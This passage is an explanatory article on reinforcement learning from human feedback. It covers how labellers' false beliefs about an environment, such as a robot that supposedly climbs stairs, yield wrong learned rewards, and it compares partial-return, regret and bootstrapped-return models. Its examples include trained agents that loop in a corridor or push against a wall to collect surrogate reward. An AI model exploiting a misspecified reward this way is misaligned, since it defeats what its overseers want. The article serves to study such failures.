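# Wrong rewards from accurate preference labels: when the labeller has a false model of the environment

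## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and where beliefs enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person, the labeller, compares two examples of what the system does and picks the better one. A program fits a numerical reward to many such picks, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system to earn as much of that reward as it can. The method suits goals that people recognise easily but struggle to write as a formula. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and video games, and it is now a standard step in training the language models behind chat assistants, where the labeller compares two written answers.

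A labeller's choice depends on what they want and on what they believe about the system's abilities, how its surroundings will respond, and what is happening out of view. If those beliefs are false, the program can learn a reward that nobody wants, even when the labeller answers every question honestly and consistently.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard parts. For example, suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. Its state is its situation at one moment, such as where it stands and whether it still holds the parcel. In each state it takes an action, such as a step forward. The dynamics are the rules that determine which state follows. In general they give probabilities, since a wheel may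 slip. The reward is a number attached to each step. Here, delivery adds 10 and every step subtracts 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The delivery task has no discount factor, which many tasks use to shrink later rewards.

The value of a state is the expected total future reward from that state under a given policy and dynamics. If the robot stands at a ramp four steps from the door and heads straight there, the value is 10 − 4 = 6. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than the policy's usual choice. Standing still at the ramp for one step earns a reward of −1 and leaves a value of 6, for a total of 5, so its advantage is 5 − 6 = −1. Regret is the negative of an action's advantage under an optimal policy.

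The true reward expresses what the labeller wants for its own sake, while a value is a forecast of future reward. If a door turns out to be locked, the value of standing in front of it falls, but the true reward stays the same.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the method that most later work starts from. The goal was to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them a score. A program cut the agent's behaviour into segments, which are short sequences of states and actions, and showed them to a labeller in pairs as video clips of one to two seconds. The labeller chose the better clip, said they were equally good, or declined to compare them.

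Learning from such choices takes a preference model: a formula that links the probability of each choice to a reward function. Christiano and colleagues scored a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards earned inside it. With G(A) for the partial return of segment A, their formula amounts to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

This is the logistic curve, called the Bradley–Terry model when used this way. Two segments with equal partial returns give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95.

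The rewards are unknown at the start, so the program fits a reward function to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. It starts with an arbitrary function, usually a neural network, computes the probability of each recorded choice under that function, and adjusts the network to make those choices as probable as possible. If labellers see one pair many times and pick A in a fraction p of the trials, the fitted gap G(A) − G(B) is log(p / (1 − p)). The fitted function is a surrogate for the true reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on this surrogate, the new policy produces new clips, and the cycle repeats.

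With 700 human comparisons per task, the method trained agents in eight simulated robotics tasks to perform nearly as well as agents trained on the real score. It also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Newer methods still use segment comparisons. *PAWS* (2026) argues that people's preferences over long stretches of behaviour are hard to elicit reliably, so it trains an advantage function on segment comparisons. *SP3O* (2026) trains a policy on them without a separate reward model.

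Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the practice tacitly assumes the surrogate reward leads to the same best policy as the true one. The partial-return formula also assumes that the labeller judges only what the clip shows. Christiano and colleagues tried to get such labellers by telling their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". But they also had the Atari contractors play each game for five minutes first, which could have given them beliefs about what happens next.

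People probably cannot keep those beliefs out. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) observe that a choice between two cars may depend on how well each will age. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues noticed that labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, even before any car had been passed. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people choose by anticipated reward, citing a different result from the same experiments, in which the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. This is weak evidence, because Christiano and colleagues reported that result for runs with 1,400 labels, all supplied by a script that compared the actual partial returns. Better evidence comes from people comparing routes in a delivery game, and from the human study in *A Descriptive and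 Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), where priming people about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

### The robot at the foot of the stairs

Suppose the labeller does look ahead. Two segments begin at the same spot in the building and last two steps each. Segment A ends at the foot of a staircase, one step from the door by the stairs. Segment B ends at the ramp, four steps from the door. The labeller thinks the robot can climb stairs, but it cannot, so from the foot of the staircase it has to walk seven steps round to the door.

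| | A: foot of the stairs | B: ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return (two steps) | −2 | −2 |
| Future reward the labeller expects | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Labeller's score | 7 | 4 |
| Future reward in fact | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| True total | 1 | 4 |

The labeller scores A 3 points higher than B, so the labeller picks A with a probability of about 0.95. In 10,000 showings, the labeller would pick A about 9,526 times and B about 474 times.

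Under the true reward, both segments have a return of −2, so the partial-return formula predicts an even split. But the labels favour segment A by 9,526 to 474. To fit them best, a learner that uses this formula must give segment A a surrogate return log(9,526 / 474) ≈ 3.0 higher than segment B's. A single comparison doesn't determine how those 3 points are divided between A's two steps. If the learner treats the stretches of corridor as interchangeable, it assigns all 3 points to the foot of the stairs, which then has 3 more reward than the ramp. However the points are divided, a robot trained on the same two-step task goes to the stairs, because that path earns more surrogate reward in total. It then makes its seven-step detour and finishes with a true return of 1, whereas the ramp would have given 4.

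This result depends partly on the two-step limit. If the task instead ran until delivery, and the learner had the correct step penalties and delivery reward and awarded the 3 points at the stairs only once, the bonus would exactly offset the three extra steps of the detour. The robot would then have no reason to prefer either route. The harm from a false surrogate therefore depends on the task in which the robot later uses it.

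The learner's difficulty is that the same record fits two different people. One wants the parcel delivered and thinks the robot can climb. The other simply likes to see the robot at the foot of the stairs. Marklund and Van Roy connect the problem to Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty, which represents a person's goals by a utility function and their beliefs, separately, by probabilities. The partial-return formula has a place for goals and none for beliefs, so any effect of belief on the choices has to show up as reward. (Their own preference model, the bootstrapped return, adds the labeller's estimate of the last state's value to the partial return.)

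A well-informed labeller would not have taught this learner the true reward either. That labeller would score A at 1 and B at 4, so the learner would give the ramp 3 points more reward than the stairs, although each path only subtracts 2 points. The error would be harmless here because it would send the robot the right way. The learner's formula causes the error by treating value as reward, and the labeller's false belief determines which way this error sends the robot in this task.

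### Two senses of an accurate label

A label can be called accurate because it is faithful to the labeller's judgement, meaning that it matches the labeller's preference given what the labeller believes. It can also be called accurate because it is correct about what will happen, meaning that the segment marked as better leads to more of what the labeller wants. The 9,526 picks of A are faithful but incorrect. "Accurate label" is best kept for the faithful kind, since that is what the preference model is meant to describe.

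The difference between a label that misreports a preference and one that accurately reports a preference based on a false belief matters when someone tries to repair the data. The usual repairs for wrong labels assume random slips around a right answer, and the staircase labels are not slips. It is still partly fair to call them wrong, because the labeller picked the worse path, and the distinction makes no difference to whoever is waiting for the parcel. If the contractors had been answering the question "which robot will deliver sooner?", a pick of A would just be a wrong answer.

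The simplest fix is to allow for noise in the formula. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. The staircase labeller picks A slightly more than 95% of the time, so no finite gap in surrogate reward can match the labels, and fitting keeps widening the gap in favour of the stairs until something else in the training procedure stops it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Robust DPO, a newer correction for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. It assumes that each label has been flipped with a fixed probability, typically 5% to 20%. Correcting for random flips always moves a majority preference further from 50%, so Robust DPO would also strengthen the preference for the stairs.

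*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters labels by comparing each one with the reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that agree with the prediction, sets aside those that disagree, and reverses those that disagree strongly. It measures disagreement, in effect, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. Once the model has learned the staircase data, a pick of A scores 0.05 and a pick of B scores 3.0. The filter is therefore most likely to set aside or reverse the 474 picks of B, the only labels that happen to be right about the robot. The filter clearly helped in Cheng and colleagues' tests, but those mainly used labels that a script had flipped at random, so they don't show whether it helps with a mistake that most of the labels share. *TREND* (2025) uses three reward networks that screen labels for one another, and reports high success rates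 with up to 40% of labels noisy. It also uses a few expert demonstrations, which might help at the staircase if the expert knows the robot cannot climb, because they add information that the labels lack.

Agreement checks also miss a false belief that every labeller shares. Two labellers who both think the robot can climb stairs will agree on this pair about 91% of the time, and so will two who both know it cannot, though they will usually agree on the other answer. If labellers' beliefs differ, agreement drops and the check works. Comparing labellers' answers with their own earlier ones also misses a false belief that stays the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports plenty of inconsistency in real data, including one annotator who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper lists the marks of a genuine preference,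 including stability over time, indifference to wording and power to predict what the person actually does. A preference based on a settled false belief about stairs would have all of these marks. The paper notes a similar limit, that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" looks perfectly reliable.

Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. The fitted gap is uncertain by about 0.5 either way with 100 labels and by about 0.05 with 10,000. Both estimates centre on 3, while estimates from a well-informed person's labels would centre on −3. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works out the general case. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people whose choice probability has shifted by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, however many labels there are. The paper is about stress among raters, which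 it presents as a hypothesis still to be tested, but the algebra does not depend on the cause. In the staircase example, even a mistaken minority distorts the fitted reward. If a fifth of the labellers think the robot climbs, the ramp's lead shrinks from 3 points to about 1.2, and if half of them do, the lead disappears.

Marklund and Van Roy show that a partial-return learner can rank two actions in the wrong order even with unlimited data. In their example, the better action earns 0.5 and the worse earns 0, but the better action's clip ends in a state that the labeller values at −1, and the worse action's clip ends in a state valued at +1. The labeller's totals are −0.5 and 1, so the labeller usually prefers the worse action's clip. If that pair comes up often enough, the learner ranks the worse action higher. This can happen whether the state values are correct or mistaken, because the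 learner wrongly assumes that the labeller compares only the rewards earned within the clips.

Other work on reward learning also attributes much of the error to how the learner interprets a person's choices. In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that wrongly assuming a person is near-rational damaged the inferred reward far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In a shopping example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a person who cannot judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits takes the flashy one, and a robot unaware of this infers that the person likes flashy packaging. In the extreme case, such a robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

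Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a more hopeful result, though for people demonstrating a task rather than comparing clips. Under certain conditions, the expected error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the learner's model of the person. The main condition is roughly that an action which becomes less appealing as some part of the reward grows does not become more appealing again as that part grows further. If the person has false beliefs about the dynamics, the model error is in turn at most proportional to the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the transition probabilities the person believes in and those the learner assumes. Small misjudgements should therefore do limited harm, and Hong and colleagues' simulations on grid mazes and a lunar-landing game support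 this. They also proved that without the condition an arbitrarily small model error can produce a very large reward error, but only with a demonstrator contrived for the purpose. The bound is of little help in the staircase example, because a labeller who is certain that the step up succeeds, when it always fails, puts the gap at its maximum by being wrong about a single transition.

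## Route comparisons in a delivery game

The staircase labeller goes wrong by considering what comes after the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested whether real people also do this. Participants compared short drives in a simple game. The researchers had set the game's rewards, so they could work out what lay ahead of the van after each clip and check whether it affected the choices.

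### The game and the labels

A delivery van moves one cell at a time across a 10-by-10 grid. It gains 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the trip. Any other step takes away 1 point on ordinary road or 2 on brick. A coin in the cell adds 1 point, and a roadblock takes away 1 more. Knox and colleagues wanted bad driving to be easy to spot but the best route to be hard to work out from most cells, as in many real tasks.

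Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts, played practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and drove the real map twice. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips, choosing one clip, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, but kept the data of only 50. Of the others, 58 scored too low on a quiz about the rules, and 35 had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The 50 supplied 1,812 labels on 1,245 pairs, not counting "can't tell" answers. This screening removed many of the people most likely to have false beliefs about the game, so the results come from fairly well-informed labellers.

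To choose the pairs, a program listed every distinct three-step segment and paired each with every other, giving nearly 30 million pairs. It sorted them by the difference in partial return and by the difference in how much each segment raised or lowered the value of the van's position. The researchers sampled across this range and deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and regret predict opposite preferences. They later added a second batch, which included trips that end before the third step. Its only purpose was to help the partial-return model, which had learned very badly from the first batch.

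### Regret as a score

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a segment by its regret, added up over its steps. When every action has a certain result, as in this game, the sum simplifies to

regret(A) = V(first state) − [G(A) + V(last state)]

Here G(A) is the partial return and V is the value of a state under the true dynamics and an optimal policy. The bracket is the best total that the van can still reach after driving the segment, so regret measures how far the segment has lowered that total. A segment made of optimal steps has a regret of 0, and any other segment has a positive regret. The choice probability follows the same logistic curve as before, now favouring the lower regret:

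P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

Suppose each step gives a reward of -1, there are no other rewards, and the van starts ten steps from its destination. In one segment the van drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away.

| | Two steps towards | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the first state | −10 | −10 |
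| Value of the last state | −8 | −12 |
| Regret | −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 | −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 |

The partial-return formula predicts an even split, while the regret formula predicts that people choose the segment that makes progress about 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues open their paper with a similar pair and expect readers to favour progress. They also found in their labels that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it started, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

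In games of chance, the regret model scores each action by its advantage, regardless of its outcome. Under this model, a lottery ticket that costs more than it pays on average is therefore a bad purchase even if it wins, whereas partial return favours the winning ticket.

### How well each formula predicted the choices

Knox and colleagues scored each formula by its average loss on labels held back from the fitting. The loss on each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's choice. The last column below converts each average loss back into a typical probability.

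| Formula | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Regret's three parts, freely weighted | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret did better than partial return, but it was still a weak predictor of any single choice. In the freely weighted formula, with the weight on partial return set to 1, the best-fitting weights were 0.94 for the value of the last state and −0.53 for the value of the first. Under regret these would be 1 and −1, and under partial return both would be 0. People therefore counted what lay ahead of the van almost as much as the rewards they had watched it collect, but they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as regret does. The bootstrapped return doesn't adjust for starting position at all, so these labellers were somewhere between it and regret.

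Careless clicking doesn't explain why partial return did worse. Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer to the formulas, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but this improved none of them.

People can also prefer a segment with a lower partial return for reasons unrelated to the future. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a robotics study in which five volunteers compared clips with each segment's return printed above them. In some comparisons, most volunteers still chose the lower return, which the paper attributes to high-scoring movements that look clumsy or indirect. The delivery game is better evidence that people look ahead because Knox and colleagues could calculate the value of each position and show that choices varied with it.

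Other researchers have since built on the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated labellers that compare whole journeys, on the grounds that partial-return labels for short segments do not match human judgements. If two journeys start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, there is nothing left to forecast, so the two formulas give the same answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models that reason in steps. It argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue, and may reverse their preference if they expect it to go badly.

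### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Most reward learners still use the partial-return formula. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023 preprint; AAAI 2024) shows what such a learner produces when people label by regret instead. The learner fits a score to each step so that the sums over segments explain the choices. Regret is the negative of a sum of advantages, so the best-fitting scores are the optimal advantages. The learner then uses them as if they were rewards.

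For the parcel robot, a step towards the door, a step away from it and standing still all have a true reward of −1, but their advantages are 0, −2 and −1 respectively. The step that delivers the parcel also has an advantage of 0, so the surrogate does not include the 10 points for delivery.

A robot trained on these exact advantages would still behave correctly. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage. A policy can therefore earn at most 0 in total, and it earns exactly 0 only if it always takes a best action. The policies that earn 0 are the same ones that are optimal under the true reward.

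This is a special case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. They showed that a designer can choose any function Φ of the state and add a bonus of Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step without changing which policies are optimal. (With discounting, the discount factor multiplies the first term.) Along a path the bonuses cancel, except for the first and last values of Φ, so an agent that returns to where it started gains nothing from them. If Φ is the optimal value V, the shaped reward is

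r + V(next state) − V(current state)

which is the advantage when actions have certain results. Shaping of this kind also speeds up training, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best. In simulations on 100 grid tasks, Knox and colleagues found that a standard algorithm learned faster from a fitted advantage function than from the true reward.

### When the agent can go round in circles

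A fitted advantage function can predict every label perfectly and still contain a large error. Adding the same constant to the score of every step raises the totals of two equal-length segments by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change and the labels don't determine the constant. An error in the constant is harmless if every task lasts a fixed number of steps, but it matters if the agent's actions determine when the task ends.

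Suppose the fitted scores for the parcel robot are all 1.5 too high. A step towards the door now scores 1.5 and standing still scores 0.5. A robot trained to maximise total reward will never deliver the parcel, because it can collect reward in the corridor forever. Any shift greater than 1 has this effect. Without this training, a robot that took the highest-scoring action in each state would still walk to the door, because the shift doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

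Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, using labels that a script generated from the regret formula. In each run, they compared an agent trained with the fitted advantage as its reward with an agent that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the researchers could predict which agent would do at least as well from whether the most rewarding loop (a path that returns to its starting state) had a positive or negative total reward. The trained agent never finishes if the total is positive and always finishes if it is negative, even in tasks where it would do better to continue forever.

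The same weakness appeared with the human labels from the delivery game. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, training on only the first batch gave a partial-return learner a score of −12.7 and a regret learner a score of 0.999. Removing only the trips that end early from the full data gave the same two scores. These trips help because the learner treats a finished trip as continuing with steps worth 0, which gives it a reference point for setting the constant. Both learners came close to the best policy with all the labels, but the regret learner did so more often with batches of roughly 18 to 90 labels.

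The repair assumes that people treat the time after a trip as worth nothing, which may be false if the van could go on to another job. It also reduces the error without removing it. Knox and colleagues warn that even with the repair, training often introduces an arbitrary bias towards finishing or not finishing.

The paper also suggests a new way to interpret how developers train chat assistants. In the systems it discusses, the learner scores each complete answer as a single step, and training looks for the highest-scoring answer without adding up scores over the conversation. No loop can form, so the same program works whether its scores are rewards or advantages. This may help explain why the method works well with a formula that describes people poorly, though the paper offers no new data on how people compare answers.

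### What the labeller has to know

The guarantee about optimal policies depends on which dynamics and policy the values assume. In the regret formula, V is the value under the true dynamics and an optimal policy, so the formula describes a labeller who knows both, or at least judges segments as if they did. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, and that this will be less true when people have less expertise.

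The staircase labeller does not meet this condition. If the stairs and the ramp are the only routes, the labeller believes the best possible total is 7, which gives the stairs a regret of 0 and the ramp a regret of 3. The best possible total is actually 4, so the stairs have a regret of 3 and the ramp has a regret of 0. A learner given many such labels would recover the advantages for a robot that can climb, and the guarantee would apply to that imaginary robot. The same would happen on a grid with walls that the labeller thinks are open. Labellers may also be wrong about how well the agent will act after the clip. The priming in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* altered this belief.

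Even well-informed labellers may not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The bonuses in potential-based shaping cancel only if each step subtracts the full value of the state it leaves, and the delivery labels suggest people subtract about half. With no subtraction, the learner treats value as reward, the error studied in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). The delivery labels still produced near-optimal driving when the learner had enough of them, so the incomplete subtraction did little harm on that map.

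*SP3O* proposes a preference model between partial return and regret, which includes a forecast of future reward but assumes less about the labeller's knowledge. It argues that people can learn enough from watching segments to extrapolate to later states and actions. That seems reasonable if the segments show the relevant events, but it wouldn't help a labeller who only sees segments that stop at the foot of the stairs.

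### Teaching people to label as the formula assumes

A developer can try to make people follow the formula instead of fitting the formula to people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this, mostly in the same delivery game, and ran two follow-up experiments. The percentages in the table are the shares of labels that matched the target formula, first in an untreated control group and then in the treated group.

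| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score with each clip | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people to compute the score | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train them, then switch to another game | 10 | Significant shift | No clear shift |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small but significant shift | No significant shift |

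Showing the score worked well in both directions, and the labels led to better learned rewards. But computing the score requires the true reward, and anyone who has the true reward doesn't need the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat this experiment as a proof of concept.

A more practical method is to train people to label by a given rule. Participants learned to calculate either the "score so far" (for partial return) or the "biggest possible final score" (for regret), then practised on example pairs with feedback. Training for regret improved the learned rewards. Training for partial return made the labels fit that formula better but produced worse rewards than the control group's labels did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from labels that follow the partial return formula. Trained participants took about twice as long as untrained ones.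 On a seven-point scale of how often participants agreed with the rule they had been taught, regret scored 6.3 and partial return 4.2.

In the first follow-up, people trained on the delivery game labelled clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. The effect of partial-return training carried over to the new game, but that of regret training did not. Fatigue is a plausible cause, because the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating (2.4 against 1.2 out of 7) and less confidence in their calculations. There was also less room for improvement, because regret already matched 73% of the control group's labels. Even so, the regret group's labels gave somewhat better learned rewards than the control group's.

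Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes shifted the labels significantly, though both rewordings led to better learned rewards. The second follow-up added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. It reused the decision-making question and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people judge by the rewards collected and where the van ended up, including the effects of luck. Neither question shifted labels significantly towards the way of judging it was meant to encourage, but the new one shifted them significantly towards regret.

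These groups were small, and the researchers excluded many people for poor understanding or inattention (19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment). But regret matched more of the control groups' labels than partial return did in the display experiment, the training experiment and the spaceship game, which supports the 2022 result.

None of the interventions corrects a false belief about the environment, but they differ in how much such a belief affects the labels. A labeller who judged by partial return would rate the stairs and the ramp equally, whether or not they thought the robot could climb. Regret training asks people to forecast, and in these experiments the feedback on their practice answers came from the true game. A labeller who had learned to compare the highest possible final scores, but thought the robot could climb, would still pick the stairs.

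## A grid whose walls the labeller thinks are open

Teaching labellers the regret rule doesn't correct their false beliefs about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy don't correct those beliefs either, but they change the learner so that it fits both a reward and a separate estimate of what the labeller expects to happen after each clip. The labeller's errors about the environment can then go into the estimate instead of the reward, and the robot trains on the reward.

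In the main example, a robot moves on a grid that contains a treasure. The labeller wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly, but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

### One pair of clips, three learners

A single row of seven cells, with treasure in cell 7, is enough to show the effect in numbers. The robot loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure, which ends the task. The left edge is a wall, so a robot that pushes against it stays in cell 1 and still loses the point. But the labeller thinks a step left from cell 1 leads straight to the treasure.

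| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Value the labeller believes in | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The robot starts in cell 2. In clip A it takes one step left and ends in cell 1. In clip B it takes two steps right and ends in cell 4. The labeller scores A at −1 + 9 = 8 and B at −2 + 7 = 5, so picks A about 95% of the time. In fact A leads to a total of 3 and B to a total of 5, so a well-informed labeller would pick B about 88% of the time.

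A partial-return learner uses only the rewards inside the clips. Clip A's true total is 1 point higher because A is shorter, but the labels imply a difference of 3, so the learner has to add 2 points to clip A. Suppose it gets the other rewards right and assigns those 2 points to arriving in cell 1. A push against the wall also ends in cell 1, so each push earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and a robot that maximises its total reward will push forever.

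A learner that uses cumulative advantage, which is the negative of regret, makes a different mistake. Both clips start in cell 2, so it interprets the labels as a cumulative advantage of 8 − 8 = 0 for A and 5 − 8 = −3 for B, which implies that going left is the best choice from cell 2. But this learner calculates values from the true dynamics, in which the left edge is a dead end, so it can explain the labels only by placing a reward there. If the robot can collect that reward only once, the reward must be 10 points to reproduce the labeller's values. A robot that starts in cell 1, 2 or 3 will then go to the left edge instead of to the real treasure at the other end of the row.

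The third learner assumes that the labeller compares bootstrapped returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−([G(A) + V(last state of A)] − [G(B) + V(last state of B)])))

The regret formula also contains V, but there V follows from the reward and the true dynamics. Here the learner fits V as a free function alongside the reward, and V need not be correct. Given enough varied clips, the learner finds a reward of −1 per step and 10 for the treasure, together with the values in the table's bottom row. The labeller's false belief shows up in V, as the 9 under cell 1. The developer then discards V and trains the robot on the reward alone. From cell 2, the robot walks right and finishes with 5 points.

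The learner can separate reward from value because they count at different times. A cell's reward counts whenever the robot acts in that cell, while its value counts only if the clip ends there. A clip that starts in cell 1 and moves away therefore includes the reward for acting there but not the 9 points the labeller expects to follow. Marklund and Van Roy give a similar example from chess, where a labeller may often choose the clip in which the opponent loses a queen. The learner should record this as a high value for the resulting position rather than a reward for the capture, since the labeller only wants to win.

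The method needs clips that last several steps and pass through the same states as other clips. Comparisons of complete chat answers don't meet this requirement. Each answer is a single step and ends in a state that occurs in no other clip, so the labels fit any division of the score between reward and value.

### The axioms and the theorem

The example doesn't show whether the separation works in general. Marklund and Van Roy answer this with their Alignment Theorem, which concerns two kinds of preference. The first is between clips, where h ≽∂ h′ means that the labeller likes clip h at least as much as clip h′. The second is between lotteries, which are probability distributions over infinite futures, and ℓ ≽ ℓ′ means that the labeller likes lottery ℓ at least as much as ℓ′. Choosing a policy for a robot amounts to choosing a lottery, so the developer needs the labeller's preferences between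 lotteries. But nobody can look through an infinite future, so the developer can only ask about clips.

A reward function r expresses the preferences between lotteries if

ℓ ≽ ℓ′ exactly when lim(γ→1) [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ′)] ≥ 0

where v(ℓ) is the expected sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) over all future steps t, and γ is a discount factor. As γ approaches 1, the lottery with the higher average reward per step wins, and a tie goes to the one that collects more reward along the way. Similarly, a pair (r, V) expresses the preferences between clips if the labeller always likes the clip with the higher bootstrapped return at least as much.

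The two axioms are:

1. *Reward representation.* Some reward function r expresses ≽.
2. *Alignment.* There is a policy π and a set of dynamics P such that, for all clips h and h′, h ≽∂ h′ exactly when L(h) ≽ L(h′). Here L(h) is the lottery that begins with h and continues according to π and P.

The second axiom describes a labeller who imagines how each clip will continue and prefers the clip with the better imagined future. The imagined π and P can be wrong, as long as under them the share of time the robot spends in each state over the long run doesn't depend on where it starts.

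If both axioms hold, the theorem states that

1. some pair (r, V) expresses ≽∂, and
2. if any pair (r, V) expresses ≽∂, then r expresses ≽.

The second part is the useful one. If a learner finds a reward and a value function that together reproduce the labeller's choices between clips, then the reward alone ranks all lotteries as the labeller would, including those the true dynamics produce, which the labeller may never have imagined.

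The proof of the first part starts from a reward function r\* that expresses the labeller's preferences between lotteries. In the imagined future, r\* has some long-run average per step, and the condition on π and P makes this average the same after every clip. Subtracting this average from each step's reward gives a relative reward whose expected sum over the whole future is finite. That sum is the relative reward inside the clip plus the relative value of the clip's last state, so the labeller ranks clips by a bootstrapped return. The imagined dynamics affect the value function in many ways, but affect the reward only through the average, a constant subtracted at every step.

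The second part of the proof shows that the reward fitting these choices is unique up to a positive multiple and a constant. Take two rewards that both fit, and rescale each so that its worst step scores 0 and its best step scores 1. Suppose they disagree about some other step, which scores 0.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second. Compare a long clip that repeats this step with an equally long clip that is half best steps and half worst steps, where both clips end in the same state so that the values cancel. The mixed clip averages 0.5 under both rewards. The first reward therefore ranks the repeated clip higher and the second ranks it lower, so they cannot both fit the same choices.

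In this argument, a clip can be any sequence of states and actions, even one that no robot could produce. To repeat a step left from cell 3, for instance, the robot would have to jump back to cell 3 each time. A real developer can only show clips that the robot can produce. Marklund and Van Roy partly make up for this by assuming the logistic formula in practice, which relates how often the labeller picks a clip to how much better the clip scores. They point out that stronger assumptions like this one can make the reward identifiable even from short clips.

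### What the axioms rule out

The condition on the long run excludes beliefs about permanent consequences. Suppose the labeller of the delivery robot thinks that a fall downstairs would permanently break the robot, while an undamaged robot would go on delivering parcels. The average reward then differs between the two futures, so no single constant can be subtracted from both, and the proof fails. Labellers probably hold many such beliefs, and a developer would especially want to learn from their judgements of irreversible damage. The condition does allow beliefs about an ending that every path reaches, like the treasure in the row of cells.

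The theorem determines the reward only up to a constant, so a robot that can finish its task may still put off finishing, like the parcel robot in the corridor.

Axiom 2 also requires the same π and P for all clips, which excludes a labeller who learns from the clips. Someone who watches the robot bump into the left wall will probably stop believing that the grid wraps around, and their earlier and later labels will then follow different value functions. Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension in which the labeller is unsure about the dynamics and updates with each clip, but they do not develop it.

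A strict reading of the axiom excludes even the simplest labeller, who judges by partial return and ignores the future. This labeller behaves as if every state had a value of 0, which may not match any future the robot could have if the rewards are not all 0. The paper fixes this by adding a fictitious state with no reward. A labeller who ignores the future makes the same choices as one who imagines the robot moving to that state after every clip and staying there, and the theorem covers the second labeller.

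Finally, the labeller has to judge by the same states that the learner records. In his lecture notes, Van Roy lists this as an open problem, because people may track a situation in their own way, and the learner would have to work out both what they track and how they reward it. A related difficulty arises if the clip hides part of what the robot did, but Marklund and Van Roy leave that to other work.

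### Two labellers on a 5-by-5 grid

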